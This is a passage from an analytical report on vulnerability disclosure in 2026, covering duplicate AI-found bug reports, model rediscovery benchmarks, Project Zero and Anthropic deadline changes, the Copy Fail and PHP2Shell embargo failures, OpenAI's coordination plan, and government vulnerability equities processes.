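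Much of the gap comes from whose discoveries the studies compare. BUSBY wanted flaws it could exploit, while people who report to Google or Mozilla, often for a reward, submit any serious flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the private searchers also used different methods, which would make them less likely to find the same flaws as others. Their sample is also small. Herr and colleagues calculate that it contains only about nine flaws a year with usable dates.

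The periods differ too. Herr and colleagues stop counting when the patch comes out, because almost nobody reports a flaw that is already public. A maker that patches slowly therefore receives more duplicate reports. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that an open-source project may need only seven days to release a patch, which leaves little time for a second report. Poor records lower the figure further. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one. Where there was time, second reports came quickly. In Chrome, 6.9% of the flaws had a second report within a month and 9.5% within three months. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%.

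Defenders most want to know how often an attacker secretly holds the same flaw. Neither study measures this, because attackers who keep quiet about a flaw appear in neither set of figures. In the slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would be ideal. As a rough guide, the higher rates suit a company whose engineers and outside reporters search its product in the usual ways, while the RAND rates suit an agency holding flaws that were hard to find.

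Herr and colleagues' data also suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If all Chrome flaws had been equally likely to attract repeat reports, about 6% of those reported at least twice would have received a third report by chance. The actual share was about 20%. For Android, the expected share was 12% and the actual share was about 30%. One flaw had eleven duplicates. A few flaws that are very easy to find would explain this clustering well, though some of it may come from flaws that took longer to patch and so had more time to collect reports.

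### Duplicate reports in 2026

Maintainers noticed more duplicate reports when large numbers of people began searching with language models. In April 2026 the Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that different groups were reporting the same problem within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. He was writing as Greg KH (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list. In May, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), the creator of Linux complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, and the project changed its guidance on such reports. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day, and most reports to the security team concern ordinary bugs, so many of these duplicates are not vulnerabilities.

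Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, which lets Linux and Windows machines share files, gave the only figure in the same discussion, estimating that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs reach the project more than once. This is one person's impression, with no stated period, so it is hard to compare with the earlier rates, but it is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. If p were one third, telling the maker would be the better choice under Rescorla's formula whenever secret attacks would do more than twice the harm of public ones.

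Bagnall also noticed that each invalid report was wrong in a different way. This makes sense, because a model can go wrong in many ways, so two false reports are unlikely to match, whereas anyone who searches the code can find a real flaw. A second, independent report of the same flaw is therefore some evidence that the flaw is real, which is useful to a maintainer with a long queue.

More people are searching for flaws, which produces more duplicates even if each searcher has the same chance of success as before. The duplicates therefore do not prove that AI tools tend to find the same flaws. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give different models the same code and compare the flaws they find.

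### Testing whether models find the same flaws

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) did this with 95 flaws that an AI system had already found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They work for AISLE, the company whose system found the flaws. They gave the old code to ten cheap models, half of them open-weight, and ran each model four times, both with and without a short briefing on the software. A stronger model judged the reports without being told which model had written each one, and accepted only those that named the right place, cause, attack and harm.

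The best single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the ten together found 85. So an attacker with cheap tools could probably find many of the same flaws if they knew where to look. The researchers used the known answers to choose which files each model examined, usually one to seven files with a median of 911 lines in total. Searching a whole project is much harder. An AI system had also already found all 95 flaws, which makes them easier for AI than flaws in general. AISLE sells a tool of this kind and benefits if customers believe that cheap models work well in such a system.

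When a model found a flaw in any of its four identical runs, it missed the same flaw in at least one other run 62% of the time. Two people who each run the same tool once will therefore often get different results, but their lists should grow more alike as they repeat the search. Running each of the four leading models once found about 68 flaws on average, slightly more than the 65 found by running the best model four times.

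Some flaws were much harder to find than others. In the runs with a briefing, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws and missed the same 11. If all the flaws had been equally hard, the expected number in each group, given the models' actual success rates, would have been less than one. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 missed flaws were in C, the language used for operating systems and many basic libraries.

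David and Gervais (2026) ran a harder test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They took six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg that they could link to Claude Mythos Preview, and gave three other models the right files and three attempts at each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six, succeeding in five of its 18 attempts. It also found a third while looking for a different flaw in the same file. Kimi K2 found none. A model the researchers call Claude Opus 4.7 found one flaw once, but the identifier they list for it contains a date in May 2025, so they may have tested a much older version.

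GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. The program copies data into a fixed-size space without checking a length that the attacker controls, much like the mistake in the image reader, and everything needed to spot it is in one place. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. Finding it requires tracking how a list changes as network messages arrive. The models usually failed because they settled too early on other suspicious-looking code in the same file.

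All six flaws were in C, which may explain why GPT-5.5 found a smaller share than the 65 out of 95 found in *HoF-Bench*. On the C flaws in *HoF-Bench*, the median model also found about a third, and the best found 62%. David and Gervais also limited the search in each attempt to 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A patient attacker might find more than GPT-5.5 did, and stronger models have come out since. Still, six flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, and Anthropic had picked its public examples partly because they were impressive.

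### Popular targets and neglected ones

Both tests start after someone has chosen the right files. In practice, an attacker's chance of finding a flaw is the chance of looking in the right place multiplied by the chance of finding the flaw there. Suppose an attacker who looks in the right place has a 60% chance of finding the flaw. If nine attackers in ten examine a famous program thoroughly, an attacker picked at random has a 54% chance of finding a given flaw in it. If only one in fifty examines an obscure library, where the flaw is no harder to see, the chance falls to 1.2%.

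This is close to Simon's answer about a critical mass of interest, and it may explain how obvious errors can survive for years while other flaws are reported several times in a week. Linux and Samba are among the most attractive projects to search, so their duplicate rates are a poor guide to those of a library with one volunteer maintainer. Such a library may get only one report in a year, which leaves no duplicates to count.

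A maintainer who gets two reports of the same flaw should assume that attackers may know about it too, because they can use the same models. The evidence for this is indirect. People who report flaws often hope for credit or a reward, which draws them to certain programs, and criminals may prefer others. There are few public examples of a flaw that both defenders and attackers knew about, and the evidence for the best known, CVE-2025-6965 in SQLite, is Google's own statement.

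The absence of duplicates is less reassuring than it used to be. Searching an obscure library once took an expert days, so hardly anyone did it, and that was most of the protection neglected software had. AI models make such searches easier and therefore more likely. Anthropic has already run its models over more than a thousand open-source projects, and an attacker with enough money could do the same.

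## When and to whom a flaw should be disclosed

Someone who finds the missing check in the image reader can publish it at once, tell only the maker, or tell nobody. The least harmful choice depends mostly on how soon an attacker would find the flaw independently and how much work publication would save that attacker. AI has changed both, so several organisations rewrote their disclosure rules in 2026.

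### Publish, keep quiet or tell the maker

Supporters of full disclosure, or publishing a flaw's details whether or not a fix exists, argue that it lets users protect themselves. A website that hears about the image reader's flaw can stop accepting pictures from strangers the same day. Supporters also argue that publication forces makers to act. In a 2007 essay that called full disclosure "a damned good idea", Schneier pointed out that a flaw hurts a company's users much more than the company. Companies used to ignore private reports, and when researchers announced a flaw without details, companies dismissed it as theoretical. Schneier thought that private reporting works only because the finder could go public instead.

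The image reader's maker took 48 days to patch the flaw after it was reported. Under full disclosure, thieves would have had the description all that time. Websites whose operators never read security notices, or couldn't do without uploads, would have had no protection.

In an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, opposed publishing the details of flaws. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, had just done great damage. Culp blamed researchers who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws the worms used. Culp argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how an attack works to install a patch, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one.

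Culp still wanted finders to tell the software's maker. Rescorla went further, arguing that a finder may do less harm by telling nobody, because attackers can learn something even from a patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found some support for this in a 2006 study of attack data, in which patches for previously unknown flaws set off a spike in attacks.

Silence fails if an attacker finds the flaw anyway, since neither the maker nor the users then know what to defend. Culp's compromise has also lost some of its value. Patches existed for the flaws that the worms used, and an attacker who compares a program before and after its patch can now recover much of what Culp wanted researchers to leave out. (Governments that keep flaws for their own use have other reasons for silence.)

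Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details later. When it works well, attackers learn the details only once users can install a fix. But the maker may be in no hurry to provide one. According to Project Zero's FAQ (2019), Google's researchers let makers decide when to release fixes for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Most finders who report privately now set a deadline, so people argue mainly about how long the deadline should be and who else should hear of the flaw before it passes.

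### What a deadline trades off

Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A body that acts for the public, such as CERT/CC, chooses T, the day on which it will publish the flaw. The maker then chooses τ, the day on which it releases a patch. Hurrying is expensive, so the maker's cost C(τ) falls as τ gets later. The users' expected losses L(τ, T) grow slowly while the flaw is secret, because attackers have to find it alone, and faster once it is public and still unpatched. The maker picks the day that minimises

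C(τ) + λ × L(τ, T)

where λ is the share of the users' losses that comes back to the maker, for example through lost customers. For society as a whole the sum to minimise is C + L. Since λ is usually well below 1, the maker tends to patch too late.

Some invented figures show how a deadline helps and when it backfires. Suppose the image reader's users lose $2,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The maker bears a fifth of these losses. Each day it delays the patch, up to day 90, saves it $1,000 in engineering costs. A tested patch takes at least 30 days, however much the maker spends. Everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released.

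| Deadline | Patch arrives | Users' losses | Extra cost of hurrying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $180,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 30 | $220,000 | $60,000 | $280,000 |

Without a deadline, a day's delay costs the maker $400 and saves it $1,000, so the maker waits. Once the flaw is public, a day's delay costs it $2,000, so it patches as early as it can. A deadline on day 10 brings the patch no sooner than one on day 30 and exposes users for 20 days, which is worse than having no deadline.

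Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, as supporters of full disclosure assume users can. An earlier deadline is more attractive when such users exist, but users without a workaround then bear more of the harm.

The model depends on makers responding to publication, and they seem to do so. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied patch releases using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. On any given day, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Open-source projects patched faster than commercial makers, and severe flaws were patched sooner. Flaws were not made public at random, so some of the difference between public and undisclosed flaws may have other causes.

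λ also varies a great deal. Open Source Security (2026) observes that vulnerabilities cost companies real money because companies have contracts and customers, and that a company can more easily put off a fix if the severity is low. A volunteer maintainer has no sales to lose and usually no money to spend on hurrying, so a deadline gives the finder much less leverage.

### From 45 days to 90, and 30 more

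In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not there was a patch. Project Zero, founded in 2014, chose 90 days. In February 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that had a fix nearly ready, after cases in which a maker's monthly release was due just after the deadline. In 2021 it adopted what became known as the "90+30" policy, holding back the details for 30 days after a fix to give users time to install it.

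By late July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a patch. After it introduced a 14-day grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. One vendor's response time had improved by 40% over seven years, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates.

This is good evidence that makers can usually meet such a deadline. It is weaker evidence that software became safer overall because, as the team acknowledges, some makers put Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others had reported.

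The team defended the 95 publications without a patch by arguing that they made little short-term difference to attackers. A typical report covered only one part of a complete attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found other flaws to use. A patch also usually followed soon after a missed deadline. This argument depends on exploits being difficult to write, and AI has made writing them easier.

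In July 2025 Project Zero started a trial of early notice, announcing about a week after each report which maker and product the report concerned and when its deadline would expire. Willis, a member of the team, explained the change by noting that many flaws were in components such as chips and their drivers. A chip maker might have a fix ready before the phone makers that use the chip had passed it on to their customers. Google's Big Sleep joined the trial.

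Willis wrote that the notices would not help attackers because they contained no technical details. That is plausible for a large product, which people already assume has flaws. It is less certain for a small library, since Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough description to find the flaw in cohttp.

### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The deadline is 90 days for now, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new policy removes the grace period and the 30 days for installation. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using, and the team may still make rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

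Three days later Anthropic announced its own change for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. After a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. Its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays the same.

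The table applies these rules to the image reader's flaw, which its finder reported on 13 May and its maker patched on 30 June.

| Rule | Details public | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 45 days | 27 June | 3 days before |
| Project Zero, 90+30 | 30 July | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, 90 days | 11 August | 42 days after |
| Project Zero, 60 days | 12 July | 12 days after |
| Project Zero, 30 days | 12 June | 18 days before |
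| Anthropic, 30 days for a serious flaw | 12 June | 18 days before |

Project Zero's current rule is easier on this maker than the previous one, because the old 30 days started when the fix came out. The later steps put pressure on the maker. Deadlines are meant to make makers hurry, and a maker that knew about a 30-day deadline probably would.

Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic writes that its old policy assumed people wrote fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that neither is still true. In the model, this means that the daily loss while a flaw is secret has risen and the earliest possible patch date is sooner. If the image reader's users lost $8,000 a day while the flaw was secret instead of $2,000, publishing 20 days too early would cost them an extra $40,000 instead of $160,000. But the maker's own share of the losses would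 then be $1,600 a day, enough to make it hurry without any deadline. Rediscovery therefore makes a short deadline less harmful, but also less necessary for a company that bears some of the losses.

Silvanovich adds that a fixed date is practical because it lets both sides automate the process. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over whether each one is really fixed.

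The two policies differ most in how long they give users to install a patch before the full details are published. If a maker fixes a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic would publish the details on day 50, and Project Zero, under its 2028 rule, on day 30. Silvanovich argues that holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and calls the assumption of instant exploitation "reasonable, though imperfect". Google has found a system that turns patches into exploits, which supports this argument. However, many models still fail to exploit flaws in well-protected programs even when given a description, so holding back the details probably slows some attackers.

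Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives makers more time for less serious flaws. Project Zero doesn't, because severity affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely an attacker is to find it. This is true, but a maintainer with ten reports and time for three would do best to start with the worst ones, and equal deadlines make that harder.

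Software makers told Project Zero that if it changed its disclosure policy immediately, flaws would be published before they had adapted. They also warned that they might fix the team's reports ahead of more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero partly agreed and phased in the change over more than a year. Anthropic promises to send a patch or temporary protection where possible, to agree a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and to work out longer schedules for software that is hard to update.

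Anthropic had not enforced its previous deadline consistently. Some serious flaws had passed 90 days without publication, and in November Anthropic gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. A deadline puts little pressure on maintainers who expect the finder not to enforce it, and Anthropic's large backlog of reported but unfixed flaws will test whether it keeps to a stricter deadline.

### Copy Fail

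A deadline determines when the public hears about a flaw, but somebody still has to decide who hears about it earlier. This choice is difficult for Linux because most people get the kernel from a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu rather than directly from its developers. The distribution's makers choose a version of the kernel, add their own fixes and pass it on.

Copy Fail was a Linux kernel flaw that let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it. It was especially dangerous on shared machines. The researchers behind Xint, Theori's AI system, reported it to the kernel's developers, who patched the main version on 1 April 2026. On 29 April the researchers published the flaw with a working demonstration. Major Linux distributions had no fix ready, so most users could not install one in the usual way. Red Hat, which makes one of these distributions, complains that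 the researchers had shared their findings with the kernel's developers but not with the vendors of systems built on it.

In one sense the researchers followed the usual practice, because they told the people responsible for the code and published four weeks after the fix. Project Zero has long considered a public change to source code roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw. By that standard, attackers could have known about Copy Fail from 1 April, so the announcement may have alerted defenders without giving attackers any new information.

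But an attacker would have had to notice that one change among many and then build an exploit, and the demonstration made both steps unnecessary. The distributions could have used the same four weeks to prepare if someone had told them which change mattered. The researchers could also have described the flaw on 29 April and held back the demonstration until the distributions had caught up. A description alone might have been enough for a capable attacker, but far more people can run a finished demonstration.

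A few days later, secrecy failed in a different way when someone leaked details of another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag. According to Red Hat, the leak forced the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to disclose the flaw on a public mailing list before anyone could develop patches.

### The dispute over embargoes

At the end of April 2026, open-source developers on a security mailing list discussed whether to treat every flaw found by a language model as already public. Clemens Lang of Red Hat gave some evidence for this, reporting that separate groups were finding the same flaws before embargoes ended.

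The Linux kernel project adopted a version of this approach in May. Anyone who finds a flaw with AI must now treat it as public and report it to the maintainers and public mailing lists, not to the private security list. The kernel documentation tells finders not to publish the input that triggers the flaw, but to say that they have it so that maintainers can ask for it privately. A finder who is unsure whether the problem counts as a security bug should report it privately.

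Torvalds's reason was that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". People who report a flaw to a private list cannot see whether somebody else already has, so maintainers spend their time on duplicates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux…*, reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years.

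The rule's drafters had reservations. When a colleague proposed that anything found by ordinary AI tools should always go to public lists, Willy Tarreau agreed in *Documentation* but wanted to add an "except..." that he didn't know how to phrase. Another concern in the *Documentation* discussion was that maintainers who had never received a security report might find a long one from a language model intimidating. Sending reports to a public list as well as to the maintainers lets other developers help them.

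A public report without a trigger still describes the flaw, and the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested could often exploit a flaw from its description alone. Many kernel flaws are harder to exploit than the ones in that test, so the rule is safer for the kernel than it would be for a web application. The rule also depends on finders admitting that they used AI.

Samba's Bagnall sees the same duplicates as the kernel's developers but argues for keeping coordinated fixes. Bagnall's reason is that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone can patch at the same time. Bagnall adds that much may depend on how people install the software. Some programs on an engineer's computer update themselves, while upgrading the cloud platform OpenStack can be a full-time job. Samba was carrying on much as before.

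Small projects have another reason to keep some reports private. The kernel's rule assumes that other people have found the same flaw, which is less likely in a library that few people search. The kernel also has many developers who can respond to a public report, while a small library may have only one volunteer, who may be away when the report arrives. If the report of the cohttp flaw had been public, attackers would have had nine days to exploit it before the fix came out.

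Red Hat has argued on both sides. Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) called for a more open process because embargoes leave most of the community out of the work. Fox, writing for Red Hat in October 2026, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Red Hat has an obvious interest in early notice, which lets a distributor have a fix ready for its customers on the day a flaw is announced. Those customers also benefit, and they are the people whom the Copy Fail announcement left without a fix.

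Embargoes are also most fragile in their reliance on trust. The security researcher Space Rogue (November 2026) described in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* how a team at the security company Semgrep prepared protection for its customers before a serious flaw became public. Other companies then published about six hours early, before the software's maker had released its patch. A single participant seeking attention can end an embargo for everyone, and more important software involves more participants.

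### PHP2Shell

The largest embargo of 2026 concerned PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs roughly 70% of websites. The flaws are in the way PHP manages memory and handles errors, and under the right conditions they let a stranger run code on a web server.

The maintainers had known about part of the problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing an outside audit's finding. Nobody could show how to attack it. The security team considered several repairs, but each could have broken existing software, created new ways to crash servers, or required changes to many add-ons. The work repeatedly stalled because the team could not reach the consensus it needed, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

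On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, which was auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. The repair immediately became the Foundation's top priority. A working attack, reported without any publication, ended the two years of private delay, although supporters of full disclosure could cite the delay itself as proof of their case.

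OpenAI, Calif, Wiz and the maintainers planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October, and gave some distributors the patch beforehand so that their users could update at once. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes the leak to someone who did not know about the restrictions. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, as saying that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the flaws and trying to write exploits. Calif's accidental video gave them more information. The maintainers moved the release forward to 21 October but could not release the fix at once because they were still packaging it.

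At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, the distributor Chainguard published software containing the fix, more than six hours before the scheduled release. The Foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploits had justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) found that these reports did not hold up. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the Foundation had watched several supposed exploits circulate the previous evening and had not identified one that worked.

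Lorenc's decision made sense for Chainguard's customers, who got the fix first, but on the evidence available that morning, it reduced their risk by increasing everyone else's. The case for releasing early would have been much stronger if a working exploit had been circulating, though it would still have been best to make that case to the whole group.

Governments took sites offline for patching without waiting for attacks, including more than 30 British government services and Dutch, German, Belgian and French government sites. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the feared wave of mass hacking had largely not happened by 30 October. The embargo may have helped, because a tested fix was ready within a day of the leak. The shutdowns or the difficulty of writing a reliable exploit may also have helped.

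The flaws stayed secret for 70 days after Calif's report. Under Project Zero's 60-day rule, the details would have come out on 10 October, 12 days before the planned release, and under a 30-day rule, on 10 September. The maintainers might have worked faster to meet an earlier deadline, but they were already working through weekends, and most of the difficulty was in choosing a fix that would not break other software. A short deadline needs an exception for cases like PHP, but a long one is dangerous in such cases because other people may find the same flaws.

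Another critical PHP flaw became public two days after the patches were released, and its fix was not expected until 19 November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). That day PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which involved an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

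On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in software that many products share. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two months of work on PHP from which it came, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
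2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, this included the White House and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.
4. When the fix and the plans for publication are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
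5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

OpenAI would decide who hears about a flaw early by considering how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers have the final say. Each participant gets only what its task requires, which may be a working exploit or a list of warning signs to look for in network records. The group would reconsider its schedule if the flaw leaked, attackers started using it, a public patch revealed it, or work on the fix stalled.

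The second and fourth stages would have prevented the failure to notify distributors about Copy Fail. They also increase the risk of a leak like the one with PHP, since every additional participant could disclose the flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties for this reason, and because it has seen such arrangements delay patches and apply inconsistent rules about whom to include. OpenAI's published criteria address the inconsistency but do less to prevent leaks, because a distributor that has kept secrets for years can still decide, as Chainguard did, to put its customers first.

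Sharing less with each participant would help. A company that writes filters needs to know what an attack looks like on the network, while a hosting company may only need to know when to have staff available. But OpenAI concedes that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and the two CVE numbers alone were enough to start the hunt for PHP2Shell.

An embargo doesn't help people whose software no longer gets updates. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses with PHP versions that the project had stopped supporting, and an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to repair such old versions, how long embargoes should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks. It has also asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to get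 into and patch systems they own but can no longer log in to.

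## Governments that learn of flaws and may keep them

A government that finds the missing check in the image reader can tell the maker, and everyone who installs the patch becomes safer. It can instead say nothing and use the flaw to read the files of a foreign ministry or a criminal gang. It can't do both for long, because its own citizens and its targets run the same program, and a patch reaches all of them.

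Rob Joyce, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House in 2017, defended keeping some flaws secret. He wanted to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Schneier (2016) had already argued in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that hoarding leaves everybody less secure. American officials have long accepted that disclosure should be the normal choice, so the dispute is mostly about how often to make exceptions.

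### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw. The United States Government (2017) published the charter on 15 November 2017. According to The Washington Times (2017), concern had grown after the government lost control of classified hacking tools and others used them in large attacks. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

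The process works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
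3. Agencies that disagree get seven business days to settle the matter. If they fail, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and decides by majority if it can't reach consensus. The losing side can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

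Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how many users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or policing, and consider whether another method would be enough. They also consider how relations with companies and allies would change if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

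The board has options between withholding a flaw and fully disclosing it. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allies in secret, or tell people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

The charter's largest exception is for agreements with outsiders, such as when a company sells the government a hacking tool and forbids it to share the details. The FBI had already met this problem in 2016, when it paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. It said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit. An agency that prefers to keep flaws secret therefore has a reason to buy tools instead of finding flaws itself. The charter also excludes flaws that researchers have found and plan to disclose quickly, as well as bad settings and products designed without security.

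There are few published counts of these flaws. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. An official report for 2023, which the journalist Kim Zetter wrote about in February 2025, listed 39 flaws disclosed that year. Ten of them had been through the process in an earlier year, so agencies had presumably kept those for a time. The report did not give the number of flaws the government still held.

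The only estimate of how many flaws the NSA holds comes from outside the government. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded from interviews, budget information and public documents that the agency probably held dozens (Fortune, 2016). His audience had guessed hundreds or thousands. The estimate is ten years old and predates AI systems that can find thousands of flaws.

### "Nobody but us"

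Keeping a flaw does little harm to a country's own people if no one else can use it. American officials call such a flaw NOBUS, for "nobody but us". In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave *The Washington Post* the example of a weakness in encryption that only somebody with "four acres of Cray computers" could use. He saw no legal or ethical duty to repair such a flaw. The image reader's flaw would not qualify as NOBUS, since anyone can write a false number into a file.

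An intruder can take over a back door even if using it requires a secret key, which seems to offer better protection than requiring a large computer. Dual EC, a method of producing random numbers that became an American standard in 2006, allowed for a hidden key whose owner could predict the numbers. Most cryptographers came to believe that the NSA had that key. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered that someone had tampered with its code. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the value on which the key depended, and so could use the back door with a key of their own.

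Keeping a flaw secret seemed to work for years with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine remotely. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that some staff had argued for telling Microsoft. The NSA told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

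On 12 May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June NotPetya, which used EternalBlue among other methods, caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. The American government attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia's armed forces.

In the NSA's defence, there is no public evidence that anyone else found this flaw in those five years, and a patch existed before either attack. But the agency had judged how likely others were to find the flaw, and others stole it instead. Earlier disclosure would also have given hospitals years rather than two months to install the patch, though some would still not have done so.

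A government can also reveal a flaw by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had been using a version of another NSA tool since March 2016, more than a year before EternalBlue leaked. Buckeye's own exploit relied partly on a flaw that Microsoft fixed in the same March 2017 update. Symantec thought the group had probably copied what it saw during an NSA attack.

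Even without theft or copying, a secret flaw is more likely to become public the longer it is kept. If about 6% of secret flaws become public each year, as in the RAND study, a flaw kept for five years has roughly a one in four chance of becoming public. An agency with 50 flaws should expect about three to become public in the first year. A NOBUS judgement therefore goes out of date quickly, and the charter's yearly review may come too late for a flaw that AI models can find.

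### Laws that send flaws to the state

The American process covers flaws that agencies find, buy or otherwise learn of. China and the European Union require companies to report certain flaws to public authorities.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
| In force | 1 September 2021 | 11 September 2026, for this duty |
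| Who reports | Makers of network products | Makers of products with digital elements |
| Which flaws | Any flaw in their products that they learn of | Flaws that a malicious actor has already exploited, on reliable evidence |
| Deadline | Two days | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Content | Product, version, technical features, harm and extent | At 72 hours, the general nature of the flaw and exploit, and any protective steps |
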